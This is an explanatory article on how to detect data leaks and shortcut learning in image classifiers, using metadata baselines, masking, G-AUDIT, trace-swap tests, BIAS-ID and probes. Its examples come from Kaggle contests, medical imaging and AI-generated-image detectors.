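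To decide whether a cue is legitimate, a developer needs to know whether it will be present when the model makes its prediction, how strongly it will correlate with the label then, and what the user already knows. The developer also needs to know whether the link will last, since a hospital can replace its scanners or change the rules for using them. For detectors of AI-generated images, someone may break the link on purpose. Even if most real photographs online are JPEGs and most fakes are not, a forger can save a fake as a JPEG in seconds.

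One way to measure how well the model will perform in use is to test it on a random sample of the images it will actually receive, with reliable labels. The test distribution then matches the one in use, but the result applies only to that place and period. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites an argument by Youssef and colleagues that passing one external test doesn't establish that a medical model generalises, and that hospitals should repeat the validation wherever they use it.

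## How can a data set be tested for leaks before a model is trained on it?

A developer can look for leaks using only the data set's files and labels. The developer tries to predict the label from the properties of the files, and then from parts of the pictures that should contain no evidence for it. If either attempt works, a model may be able to score well without learning the task. The developer can run these checks much earlier than a test on the images the model will receive in use, which requires a trained model and new labels.

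### Comparing files between classes

The developer starts with the original files, before any script has resized or padded them. A program reads each file and records its class and the following properties:

| Property | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Width, height and aspect ratio | From the decoded picture |
| File size | In bytes, and in bytes per pixel |
| Format | From the first bytes of the file, because the extension can be wrong |
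| Compression | JPEG step sizes and colour resolution |
| Camera tags | Manufacturer, model, date and editing software |
| Border area | Share of the picture taken up by outer rows and columns that have one colour or repeat their neighbours |
| Origin | Source collection, hospital or photographer, and the time of the last change to the file |

Listing the most common exact sizes in each class is better than comparing only averages, which can hide a leak. Suppose every picture in one class is 600 pixels wide, while half the pictures in the other are 400 pixels wide and half are 800. Both classes average 600 pixels, but the width always identifies the class. For categories such as camera model, Cramér's V summarises the association with class. Missing entries need their own category, because the pictures in one class may have lost their camera tags.

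### The metadata-only baseline

To test all the properties together, the developer trains a metadata-only baseline, a simple classifier that receives this table but no pixels. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, works well because it can learn exact sizes and combinations of properties. The table must not include file or folder names that contain the class.

The developer also needs to know what score to expect by chance, which they can estimate by shuffling the labels among the pictures, retraining the classifier and repeating this many times. If none of 999 shuffled runs scores as high as the run with the real labels, chance is an unlikely explanation. With 500 pictures in each of two classes, a score unrelated to the label will usually have an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54. With 50 pictures per class, the range widens to about 0.39 to 0.61, so a baseline of 0.60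 would be weak evidence of a leak. If there are several pictures of each patient, the developer should keep each patient's pictures in the same fold and shuffle the labels by patient.

A good score shows that the file properties and the labels are associated, but not why. *Leakage in files metadata*, a forum post by Oleg about a video classification contest on DrivenData, reported a score of 0.062, where lower is better, for a classifier that used only file size and last modification time. A submission that gave every video the average class probabilities scored 0.091.

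Someone replied that this might not be a leak, because static videos compress to smaller files and a small file is therefore more likely to belong to the "blank" class. Oleg agreed, but added that modification time alone also beat the average probabilities, which compression doesn't explain. The modification time matters only if competitors feed it to their models, though, because a model that receives only the video frames can't use it.

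A difference in file size between classes of photographs can come from their content as well as their compression settings, because a clear sky compresses better than a forest. To separate the two, the developer can resize all the pictures to the same dimensions, save them with the same settings and compare the file sizes again. Any difference that remains comes mostly from the content.

### Image size in three Kaggle contests

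Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, scores predictions for one part of the test set on a public leaderboard during a contest. It scores the rest, the private part, at the end. Image size predicted the label in at least one Kaggle contest and probably in two others.

Entrants in the APTOS 2019 contest had to predict the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. ktr (2019) reports in *APTOS_2019_Blindness_Detection_96th_Solution* that image height, width, their ratio and the number of pixels were enough to predict severity with a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.7 in local validation. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Its penalty grows with the square of the error, so mistaking grade 1 for grade 4 carries nine times the penalty of mistaking it for grade 2.

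On the public test set, the same properties scored only 0.03. The link between size and disease had almost disappeared there, much as file properties stopped predicting pneumonia on the official test set of children's X-rays. The developer should therefore run the baseline on the official split as well as in cross-validation. It is less clear whether the link held in the private test set. ktr quotes a competitor who finished 13th and whose impression, after seeing the private score, was that size and shape were "still useful", but this was not measured.

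In the 2020 SIIM-ISIC contest, competitors had to identify melanoma, a skin cancer, from images. According to *Melanoma Prediction Kaggle Contest*, a competitor's account, the original width and height of the images gave information about whether a lesion was malignant. The competitor guesses that doctors refer suspicious lesions to specialists, who may have better cameras.

The winning entry averaged 18 models. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) reports that four of these models also received metadata, including the file size in bytes. The models that used only images did better overall. File size may still be informative, because the metadata models also differed in other ways and the image models may have recovered the same information from the pixels.

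The winners, Ha and colleagues, also trained on about 25,000 images from earlier contests, of which 17.85% were malignant, compared with 1.76% of the roughly 33,000 images from 2020. Ranking images only by whether they came from the older or the newer set would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.75 on the combined data. The winning entry did score higher in cross-validation on the combined data (0.9845) than on the 2020 images alone (0.9600), though the older images may also have been easier to classify. The team tracked the 2020 score separately as a check.

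In Kaggle's fisheries contest, competitors identified fish in photographs from cameras on fishing boats. *What I’ve learned from Kaggle’s fisheries competition* (Shperber, 2017) says that a standard pretrained network could reach about 99% accuracy on the training set. The boat was correlated with the species, and each boat's fixed camera took many nearly identical pictures. When Shperber and a partner kept one boat out of training and tested on its pictures, accuracy was barely better than guessing.

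In Kaggle's fishery competition, an image's size could reveal which boat it came from. In *Kaggle Fishery Competition Discussion*, a forum thread, one competitor noted that size and boat were "quite correlated" and reported a log loss of around 3 to 4 on a boat left out of training. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct class. Assigning equal probabilities to the contest's eight classes would score 2.08, so the model must often have been confident and wrong. When Kaggle scored the final test set, the leading log loss rose from about 0.2 to 1.06, and the organisers' sample submission came 30th.

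None of these accounts reports how well size alone predicted the species. *Fisheries competition*, a notebook from the fast.ai deep learning course, gave a network the image size as well as the picture. This helped only in the early rounds of training, most likely because the network could already recognise the boat from the picture. Adding metadata to an image classifier is therefore a poor test for a leak, because an unchanged score could mean either that the metadata are useless or that the pixels already reveal them. A baseline trained only on the metadata avoids this problem.

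### Repeating the test on the final pixels

Some organisers ban any use of metadata, as Zindi did in *Computer vision challenge* (2020), its announcement of a contest on crop diseases. Zindi later specified that the ban included image size, aspect ratio and pixel count, because the research organisation CGIAR wanted a solution that would generalise.

A competitor then asked about shrinking an 800 by 400 picture to 128 by 64 and padding it to 128 by 128, but nobody answered. The padding would fill half of the input, so the network could detect the aspect ratio even without receiving it as a number.

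The developer therefore has to repeat the test on the pixels the network will receive. Preprocessing can create a cue that none of the files contained, like the barns' black bars, or remove one, as when a crop cuts off a coloured frame around only one class's pictures.

For this second test, the developer runs the complete preprocessing script and saves its output. A program measures the border area, average colour, fine detail and strength of the JPEG block edges in each picture. If a simple classifier can predict the label from these measurements, the final pixels may contain a leak. But some of the measurements also reflect real content, as average colour does in pictures of stained tissue.

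A few summary numbers can miss traces that a network would find. A more sensitive test is to train a network to recover each suspicious property, such as the original width, from the final pixels.

### Ranking the risks with G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* describes a method called G-AUDIT, which gives each recorded attribute, such as image width or patient age, two scores. Utility measures how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image.

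Utility is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing the attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With 500 barns and 500 churches, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If 80% of the barns and 20% of the churches have black bars, knowing whether an image has bars lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. G-AUDIT then adjusts the result for the number of categories and for chance.

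G-AUDIT measures detectability using cross-validation, so that each image's prediction comes from a network that didn't train on it. The detectability score is the mutual information between the predicted and actual values, with similar adjustments.

An attribute that correlates with the label can seem detectable even if it leaves no trace in the image. *Data AUDIT*, the earlier version of the method, showed this with photographs of skin lesions. Researchers left the pictures unchanged and assigned them an invented attribute at random, but in a way that correlated with malignancy. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance because they could recognise malignant lesions. Once the researchers accounted for the diagnosis, the attribute no longer seemed detectable.

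G-AUDIT avoids this mistake by training separate networks within each class. A network trained only on barns can't predict the original width just by recognising a barn. If it still succeeds, it must be using something else, although this could also be content, for example if one photographer's camera took all the pictures of red barns.

This approach suits cases where the disease affects how the image looks. If the label depends on the input instead, as when someone labels a medical record by judging its wording, separating the classes can create a false association, so G-AUDIT trains on all classes together.

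The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignancy as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

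The networks could recover the original height and width even though they received every picture at 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic. This supports the Kaggle competitor's remark about image size, since the 2020 contestants often added the 2019 images to their training data.

Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but gave no information about the label, so it was unlikely to be a shortcut here. Age gave more information, but it is medically relevant to skin cancer. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which attributes are legitimate evidence.

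To estimate how much damage a link with a utility of only 0.05 could do, the researchers inserted an artificial mark that a network could always detect and varied how strongly it was associated with the label. They trained a classifier at each level of association and tested it on pictures where the association was reversed. When the mark had the same utility as the image dimensions, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower than on pictures with the original association. This is an approximate worst case, because a real trace may be harder to detect and its link to the label may weaken rather than reverse.

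A negative result can mean that there is no trace or that the trace is too faint for the test to detect. In another experiment for *Data AUDIT*, researchers added artificial traces to skin photographs in 36 combinations of trace and association with the label. The test detected the trace in 32 combinations and missed it in the other four, all of which used JPEG compression at quality 90. In those four, the trace had almost no effect on classifiers trained on the same pictures. A stronger network, or one trained on more data, could still use a trace that the test missed.

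### Training without the object

G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes that someone has recorded. To look for unknown leaks, the developer can hide the object in every picture and train a classifier on what is left. If the classifier does better than one trained on shuffled labels, the surroundings contain information about the label.

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, ran this test with only eight pixels per picture. PlantVillage contains 54,305 photographs of single leaves in 38 classes, such as "potato, late blight" and "potato, healthy". The photographers placed each leaf on a grey or black background. Noyan trained a random forest on one pixel from each corner and one from the middle of each side. The forest classified 49.0% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 2.6% for random guessing.

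As a control, Noyan applied the same eight-pixel method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds. Accuracy was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The method therefore doesn't produce high scores on every data set. The plain backgrounds in PlantVillage have no natural connection with disease, so the light or camera settings most likely differed between classes.

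These differences would also affect the leaf itself. Mohanty and colleagues, whom Noyan cites, removed the backgrounds and found that accuracy fell by less than 1%. Their network may have recognised disease, or the leaves may have carried the same traces as the backgrounds. Their original network's accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on pictures from other online sources.

To see whether the leaves carried such traces, Noyan reduced each picture to one number, a measure of its blur. A classifier given only this number was right for 11.7% of whole pictures, 10.0% of leaves without background and 10.8% of backgrounds. Always naming PlantVillage's largest class, which holds about 10% of the pictures, would do about as well, so these scores are weaker evidence than the comparison with 2.6% suggests. That comparison assumes classes of equal size. Training the classifier on shuffled labels would have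 given a better baseline. The 49.0% accuracy from eight pixels is too high for class sizes to explain.

Adding pictures can create a new leak. Noyan describes an extended version with 58 classes, of which 18 contained only field photographs and 28 only laboratory photographs. A table counting the photographs in each class by origin would show this.

*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes testing plant disease classifiers on the original pictures, on only the leaves and on only the backgrounds, and summarises how much they depend on the background in a Background Bias Coefficient. It presents this as the first measurement of background bias in plant disease recognition, but Noyan's eight-pixel test came four years earlier.

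### X-rays with the lungs hidden

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, applied this kind of test to four collections of chest X-rays. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels. On a square image, this hides about 69% of the area, including most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet to identify which collection each image came from.

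For every pair of collections, the AUROC was between 0.928 and 0.999. The researchers then tried to remove the differences by cropping the images to similar proportions and evening out their contrast, but with a smaller black square, the AUROC was still between 0.921 and 0.997. Many COVID-19 studies took all their positive images from one of these collections and their negatives from others, so a classifier could have done well in them without using the lungs.

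In a second experiment, also with the lungs hidden, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the others, then tested it with negatives from the collection they had left out. The AUROC was 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the left-out collections, much closer to 0.5. It was 0.36 for the third, which contained only children's X-rays. These images looked unlike the negatives used in training, so the network tended to mistake them for COVID-19 images.

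Maguolo and Nanni recommend that every study using the COVID-19 collection also report how well a model can identify an image's source, which would help readers judge how much of the result comes from the lungs. The black-square test doesn't show which cue the network used, because the visible edges contain shoulders, text markers and signs of the patient's age as well as traces of processing.

In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues ran a similar test on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained separate networks on whole images, images without the lungs and images of the lungs alone. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), every network had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, the AUROC was still 0.74 when a black rectangle covered the lungs.

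They also trained a classifier on only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUROC was 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks trained on images without lungs did better, so these three facts can't account for all of their performance.

Some of the remaining evidence could be medical, such as fluid visible outside the masked area or an enlarged heart. To check this, the researchers showed a radiology resident a sample of the images. With the lungs masked, the resident found only 2 of 35 instances of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart. This suggests that the networks used cues that doctors don't, although the study included only one resident and 75 images.

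The networks trained with a rectangle over the lungs had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58 on X-rays from another collection, so most of what they had learned was specific to PadChest. One possible cue is the image's original shape, because the researchers added black padding where necessary to preserve the aspect ratio. They didn't test whether the networks used this cue, and they describe their method as a way to assess the risk of shortcuts, not to prove that a model uses one.

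### When the mask reveals the label

Masking can introduce a leak of its own. If a script blacks out skin lesions along their exact edges, a network could still recognise many malignant lesions from the shape of the black area, because they often have irregular outlines.

Masking the object with a rectangle drawn around it hides its outline but still reveals its size and position. A square of the same size in the same place on every image, like the one Maguolo and Nanni used, reveals neither, but may leave parts of a large object visible. The developer can check whether the masks leak the class label by training a classifier on the masks alone, with every pixel outside the mask set to the same grey.

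Sourget and colleagues found signs of the problem in Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 eye photographs labelled for glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone isn't an indicator.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Disc only, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
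| Disc only, in a rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, masked along its outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

The network did no better than chance with the rectangle hidden, which suggests that the rest of the photograph contained no useful shortcut. But the network that saw only the disc did better with the exact outline than with a rectangle, so the outline may have helped.

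The researchers then enlarged the mask for only one class at a time. When they enlarged it on the glaucoma photographs, even by the smallest amount, the AUROC of the network trained on discs cut out along their outlines rose to 1.0. A larger opening also shows more of the surrounding eye, so mask size may not be the only cause. Still, the network was probably using disc size as evidence of glaucoma. Covering the disc with a rectangle couldn't have exposed this shortcut, because it removed the misleading cue along with the real signs of disease.

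## How can a trained model be tested for reliance on preprocessing traces?

A developer can test whether a trained model relies on a preprocessing trace by changing the trace, keeping the image content the same and measuring how the prediction changes. Tests on the data set alone show only which cues a model could use. The developer measures each class separately, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over all images.

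A developer can test for reliance on black bars by painting 28 black rows across the top and bottom of each church picture. If the classifier now labels most of them "barn", it relies on the bars. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for this kind of test. They take pictures that lack the cue and that the model doesn't assign to the class linked with it, add the cue, and measure the fraction that the model then assigns to that class. If 90 of 100 churches are now labeled "barn", the score is 0.9. They treat a score above 0.85 as reliance on the cue and a score below 0.1 as no reliance.

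### Matching the change to the trace

Each kind of trace needs its own change and its own control:

| Trace | Change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Border padding | Fill the border with another colour, mirrored content or noise | The same fills on pictures that show none of the classes |
| Crop | Shift or widen the frame while keeping the object the same size in pixels | The same shift in the other class |
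| Original size | Shrink the file to the other class's usual size before the normal script runs | A blur that removes about as much detail |
| Compression | Save the picture in the other class's format and quality | The same files given to models trained on other data |

The padding swaps that exposed the aeroplane classifier were a test of this kind.

The developer should make the change at the step where processing differed between the classes. In the birds' nest example, the developer can reduce the 448-pixel square from a picture without a nest to 192 pixels before the script enlarges it to 224. The picture still shows the same trees, but it now carries the same enlargement traces as the pictures with nests.

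A model's reliance on compression can be tested with images from only one class. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* saved 80 real photographs in 133 combinations of size and compression, and measured how far each version's score moved from that of a large, lossless copy. With the simplest form of the paper's detector, the root-mean-square shift was 0.91 times the standard deviation of real photographs' scores. Every version of a photograph showed the same scene, so only the format and size could have caused the shift.

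Size is harder to change without side effects. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) compared two detectors on Synthbuster, whose fakes are much smaller than the real photographs from RAISE. Shrinking the photographs to match keeps the whole scene but adds resampling traces, while cropping them avoids resampling but keeps only a small part of the scene. At the same false-alarm rate, Pandey's detector found 4.4 percentage points more fakes than its rival when the photographs were shrunk, but 9.7 points fewer when they were cropped. A developer who tests only one version could draw the wrong conclusion.

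### Separating a learned cue from lost information

Changing a preprocessing trace can also destroy evidence the model legitimately uses, so accuracy may drop even if the model didn't rely on the trace. The test with uncompressed portraits avoided this problem because real photographs have no generator traces to lose.

Another way is to give the altered files to other models. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* describes a detector trained on real photographs stored as WebP and fakes stored as JPEG. On new pictures from the same collection, its area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) was 0.9999, where a perfect detector would score 1 and guessing about 0.09. When the researchers saved the test fakes as WebP too, the PR-AUC fell to 0.7254.

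If WebP compression had destroyed the evidence, other detectors should have performed worse too. But the PR-AUC of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07, rising for some and falling for others. This control is weaker than it looks, because those detectors already performed poorly on these pictures, so their scores had little room to fall. A second detector, which the researchers trained on the same collection with a different encoder, is a better comparison. Its PR-AUC fell by only 0.032, so the WebP files must still have contained useful evidence.

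Every real picture in Chameleon, a benchmark of pictures from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is. Removing this difference means resizing pictures and saving them again, which can itself make detectors perform worse. In Pandey's experiments, one resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, lowered the trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 percentage points. Pandey therefore built a size-matched version of Chameleon and a control version that was processed but not size-matched. Without the control, a developer could mistake the effect of the processing for the loss of a size shortcut.

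The developer should also check that the test script doesn't add a cue. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) does this by randomly splitting the real pictures into two groups and training the same network to tell them apart. Accuracy above chance would mean the pipeline treats the groups differently. This control can't reveal differences between the sources of real and generated pictures, because both groups are real.

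### The direction of the shift

BIAS-ID, the method of Ricker and colleagues, uses the direction of the change to distinguish bias from fragility. A detector gives each picture $x$ a score $C(x)$ between 0 (real) and 1 (fake). If $T_l$ is a transformation at level $l$, such as JPEG compression at quality 80, the score shift is

$$\Delta_{T_l}(x)=C(T_l(x))-C(x).$$

A positive shift means the detector's output moved toward "fake", and a negative shift means it moved toward "real". For each level, $r_l$ is the average shift for the real pictures and $f_l$ is the average shift for the fakes.

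Suppose compression moves a detector's average score from 0.10 to 0.35 for real pictures and from 0.90 to 0.65 for fakes. The shifts of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel. The detector has become less certain about both classes, as it would if compression had erased evidence. Now suppose the average score falls from 0.40 to 0.10 for real pictures and from 0.90 to 0.50 for fakes. These shifts add up to −0.70, so compression moves the scores of both classes toward "real" on average.

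The aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) adds the two mean shifts at each level, drops the sign and averages the results over the $n$ levels tested:

$$\mathrm{ATS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l}|r_l+f_l|.$$

It ranges from 0 to 2. Taking the absolute value at each level prevents a shift towards "real" at one quality from cancelling a shift towards "fake" at another.

The interpretation assumes that a detector without evidence gives a score near 0.5, but some detectors may classify a picture as real whenever they find no generator traces. If compression erased those traces, the average score for fakes might fall from 0.95 to 0.05 while the average for real pictures stayed at 0.05. The ATS at that level would be 0.9, even if the detector had learned nothing about JPEG. The shift for real pictures is therefore worth measuring separately. A large one is better evidence of bias, because those pictures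 had no generator traces to lose.

### Three detectors with known faults

To demonstrate the method, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on the same 800 real photographs and 800 matching fakes from the generator FLUX. Each detector consisted of a frozen CLIP encoder and one trained layer. They differed only in how the researchers had compressed the training pictures:

| Training pictures | ATS, real | ATS, fake | ATS, overall |
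|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes at random JPEG qualities | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real at quality 80, fakes uncompressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Real uncompressed, fakes at quality 80 | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The columns for a single class keep the sign of the shift. Compression moved the scores for both classes towards "real" in the second detector and towards "fake" in the third, as expected from their training data. The first detector's scores hardly changed until quality 10, when the scores for the two classes moved in opposite directions. Because the researchers created the faults themselves, these results are good evidence that the method can detect a compression leak.

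An ordinary robustness test would have missed the difference between the second and third detectors, because such tests usually compress all the pictures equally. To see why, imagine two detectors that respond only to compression:

| Real test pictures | Fake test pictures | Accuracy if "compressed" means real | Accuracy if "compressed" means fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | Uncompressed | 50% | 50% |
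| Compressed | Compressed | 50% | 50% |
| Compressed | Uncompressed | 100% | 0% |
| Uncompressed | Compressed | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows are the ordinary test, and both detectors score the same on it. A detector whose evidence had been erased would also score 50% on compressed pictures. The detectors' opposite rules show up only in the last two rows, where the classes differ in compression.

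Ricker and colleagues therefore tested the detectors on every combination of JPEG quality for real and fake pictures. The first detector's accuracy was high for all combinations, while the accuracy of the other two varied strongly. The ordinary test covers only the combinations in which real and fake pictures have the same quality.

The worst result in such a grid is a useful summary. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* reports an average AUROC of 0.982 for its detector on 24 test sets, but 0.946 under the least favourable pairing of formats. None of the existing detectors it tested exceeded 0.911 under their least favourable pairing.

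### Six published detectors

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors on photographs from RAISE and fakes from Synthbuster and two newer generators. These are the results for JPEG compression at qualities from 100 down to 10:

| Detector | ATS, real | ATS, fake | ATS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
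| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

RINE's overall ATS is 0.150, even though its shifts for the two classes cancel almost exactly on average. This can happen because the shifts at individual quality levels, or for individual generators, may not cancel.

AIDE had by far the largest bias. Even at quality 90, its average score fell from 0.64 to about 0.07 for real photographs and from 0.80 to 0.14 for fakes. But its accuracy and AUROC, averaged over all quality levels, were higher than on the uncompressed pictures, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that AIDE was robust to compression. Accuracy probably rose because AIDE had wrongly called many real photographs fake before compression, and compression corrected enough of those mistakes to outweigh the extra fakes that AIDE missed.

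Like part of GenImage, AIDE's training data paired ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes, so the same format leak could explain the drift towards "real". Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE's reliance on fine detail, which JPEG alters, is another possible cause. The test can't establish the cause without retraining AIDE on matched files.

Each of the six detectors showed bias under at least one transformation. B-Free, designed to avoid such biases, was stable under mild compression but more sensitive on a second pair of data sets. DRCT, RINE and SPAI responded more strongly to WebP than to JPEG, perhaps because their training data included no WebP files. UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI tended to give enlarged pictures higher scores. A detector with a low ATS can still be inaccurate. UnivFD gave uncompressed fakes an average score of only 0.34, so it missed many of them at the usual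 threshold of 0.5.

BIAS-ID works only for properties that a script can change. It can't test whether a detector associates landscapes with real photographs, because turning a landscape into a portrait would replace the whole picture. The test pictures may also have unknown biases, and the six transformations don't cover every trace. The method doesn't need many pictures. In a check with JPEG compression, 500 pictures per generator gave nearly the same ATS as 1,000, while results from 50 or 100 varied more.

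Averages can also hide large changes in individual images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* saved each of 3,000 files in eight ways and recorded the range of each file's scores. For the detector it finally chose, the median range was 0.0001, but 33% of the files switched between "real" and "fake" in at least one of the eight versions.

### Why recovering a trace doesn't prove its use

A quicker test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the trace from the model's internal features. If the probe fails, the features probably don't contain the trace in a form that a similar classifier could use. If it succeeds, the features contain the trace, but the model's final layer may not use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) raised this problem for race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* and combined several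 kinds of test to study it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the difference in six frozen encoders with 230,697 X-rays. They first trained linear probes to recover patient characteristics from the encoders' output. Then they subtracted the part of the output that a characteristic could predict linearly, retrained the classifiers for ten X-ray findings and measured how much the AUROC fell:

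| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Drop in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to recover and mattered most.

The method removes only linear information, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what was left, with an AUROC of 0.97. A classifier more complex than the linear ones in this study could therefore still use sex. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five characteristics with a nonlinear removal method, sex and race still mattered least. Because they retrained the classifiers after each removal, the results show whether the classifiers needed a characteristic, not whether the original classifier used it. A classifier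 that had relied on sex might have switched to another feature that worked equally well.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead varied how strongly a model encodes a characteristic. They trained 125 networks to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays, each with a second output that predicted the patient's age. Strengthening or reversing the training signal from this second output made the shared features carry more or less information about age. They measured how well a linear probe could recover age from each network and compared this with the network's fairness, measured by how much its error rates varied with age. If networks that encode age more strongly are also consistently less fair, they are probably using age as a shortcut.

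The researchers tested the method on three versions of the training data. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. They increased this difference to 11 years in one version and roughly balanced the ages in another. The rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness was −0.22 in the original data, −0.67 in the version with the larger age difference and 0.12 (not significant) in the balanced version. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age tended to be fairer.

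The experiment also shows why a probe alone isn't enough. Among networks whose probes predicted age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and by about 47% for those trained on the data with the larger difference.

The method is less conclusive when the correlation is weak. In skin photographs, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and a classifier was much less sensitive to acne in older people. The correlation was −0.18 and not quite significant, so Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut. But this is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a sign of a shortcut for effusion, and the difference could be due to chance.

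Brown and colleagues studied age and race, but a developer could apply their method to scanner type or JPEG quality instead of age, if it was recorded. The method needs many training runs, and it tests the training data and procedure rather than one finished model. It shows whether there is a shortcut but not how large its effect is.

### Estimating external performance by shuffling pixels

Both of these methods need to know which cue to test. Ong Ly and colleagues developed one that doesn't. They shuffle the pixels within each image, which destroys all shapes but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness, and train a new model on the result. If this model can still predict the disease, it must be using brightness values alone, and the researchers assume that such cues won't work at other hospitals. They estimate the AUROC on external data as

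$$P_{\text{est}}=P_{\text{source}}-P_{\text{shuffled}}+0.5.$$

The COVID-19 classifier's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on outside data. The shuffled version reached 0.80, so the formula predicts about 0.69. Across all 13 data sets, the formula's estimates were 0.04 too low on average, while the ordinary test results were 0.20 too high.

Some individual estimates were much worse. For heart recordings, the formula predicted 0.52, but the model reached 0.70 on external data. For CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, the ordinary test result was closer to the external results than the estimate was. The subtraction is a crude correction, because a model trained on intact images may not use the brightness cues even if a model trained on shuffled images can learn them. Some of those cues may also be real signs of disease.

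The method is also poorly suited to many preprocessing traces. Black bars change the number of dark pixels, so a model given shuffled images can still detect them. But JPEG block edges, the repeating pattern of an enlarged picture and the centring of an object depend on where pixels are. Shuffling destroys these traces along with the shapes. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses structural cues that leave the brightness counts unchanged. A good estimate therefore doesn't rule out a leak from cropping or resizing.

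### What heatmaps can miss

Heatmaps are most useful for cues in a fixed place, such as the aeroplane borders found with SpRAy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, demonstrates this with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every training picture of a car. One common kind of heatmap pointed to the square in 96% of marked pictures, and another, Grad-CAM, did so in 100%. But Grad-CAM also peaked at that corner in 92% of pictures without a square, so a highlighted region doesn't always contain the cue.

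Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps on less obvious cues by training networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class had a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. For a tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 would be identical. But when a network didn't rely on the tag, its heatmaps for tagged images still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a heatmap could wrongly suggest that the network relied on it. None of the four kinds reliably revealed that a network relied on background blur.

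In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier that relied on such a cue. Those who saw heatmaps gave a median rating of 3, even when the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier had received the warning and used a different method. That method measures how much the predictions depend on a concept that the user names, so a user who doesn't suspect compression wouldn't think to test for it.

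Compression, sharpness and resizing traces are even harder to detect with heatmaps because they can be present in every part of the picture, including the object itself, as with the chest X-rays. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes heatmaps less noisy by dividing them into blocks, ranking the blocks and comparing the rankings across a whole data set. But if a cue is equally strong in every block, the ranking may not show it.

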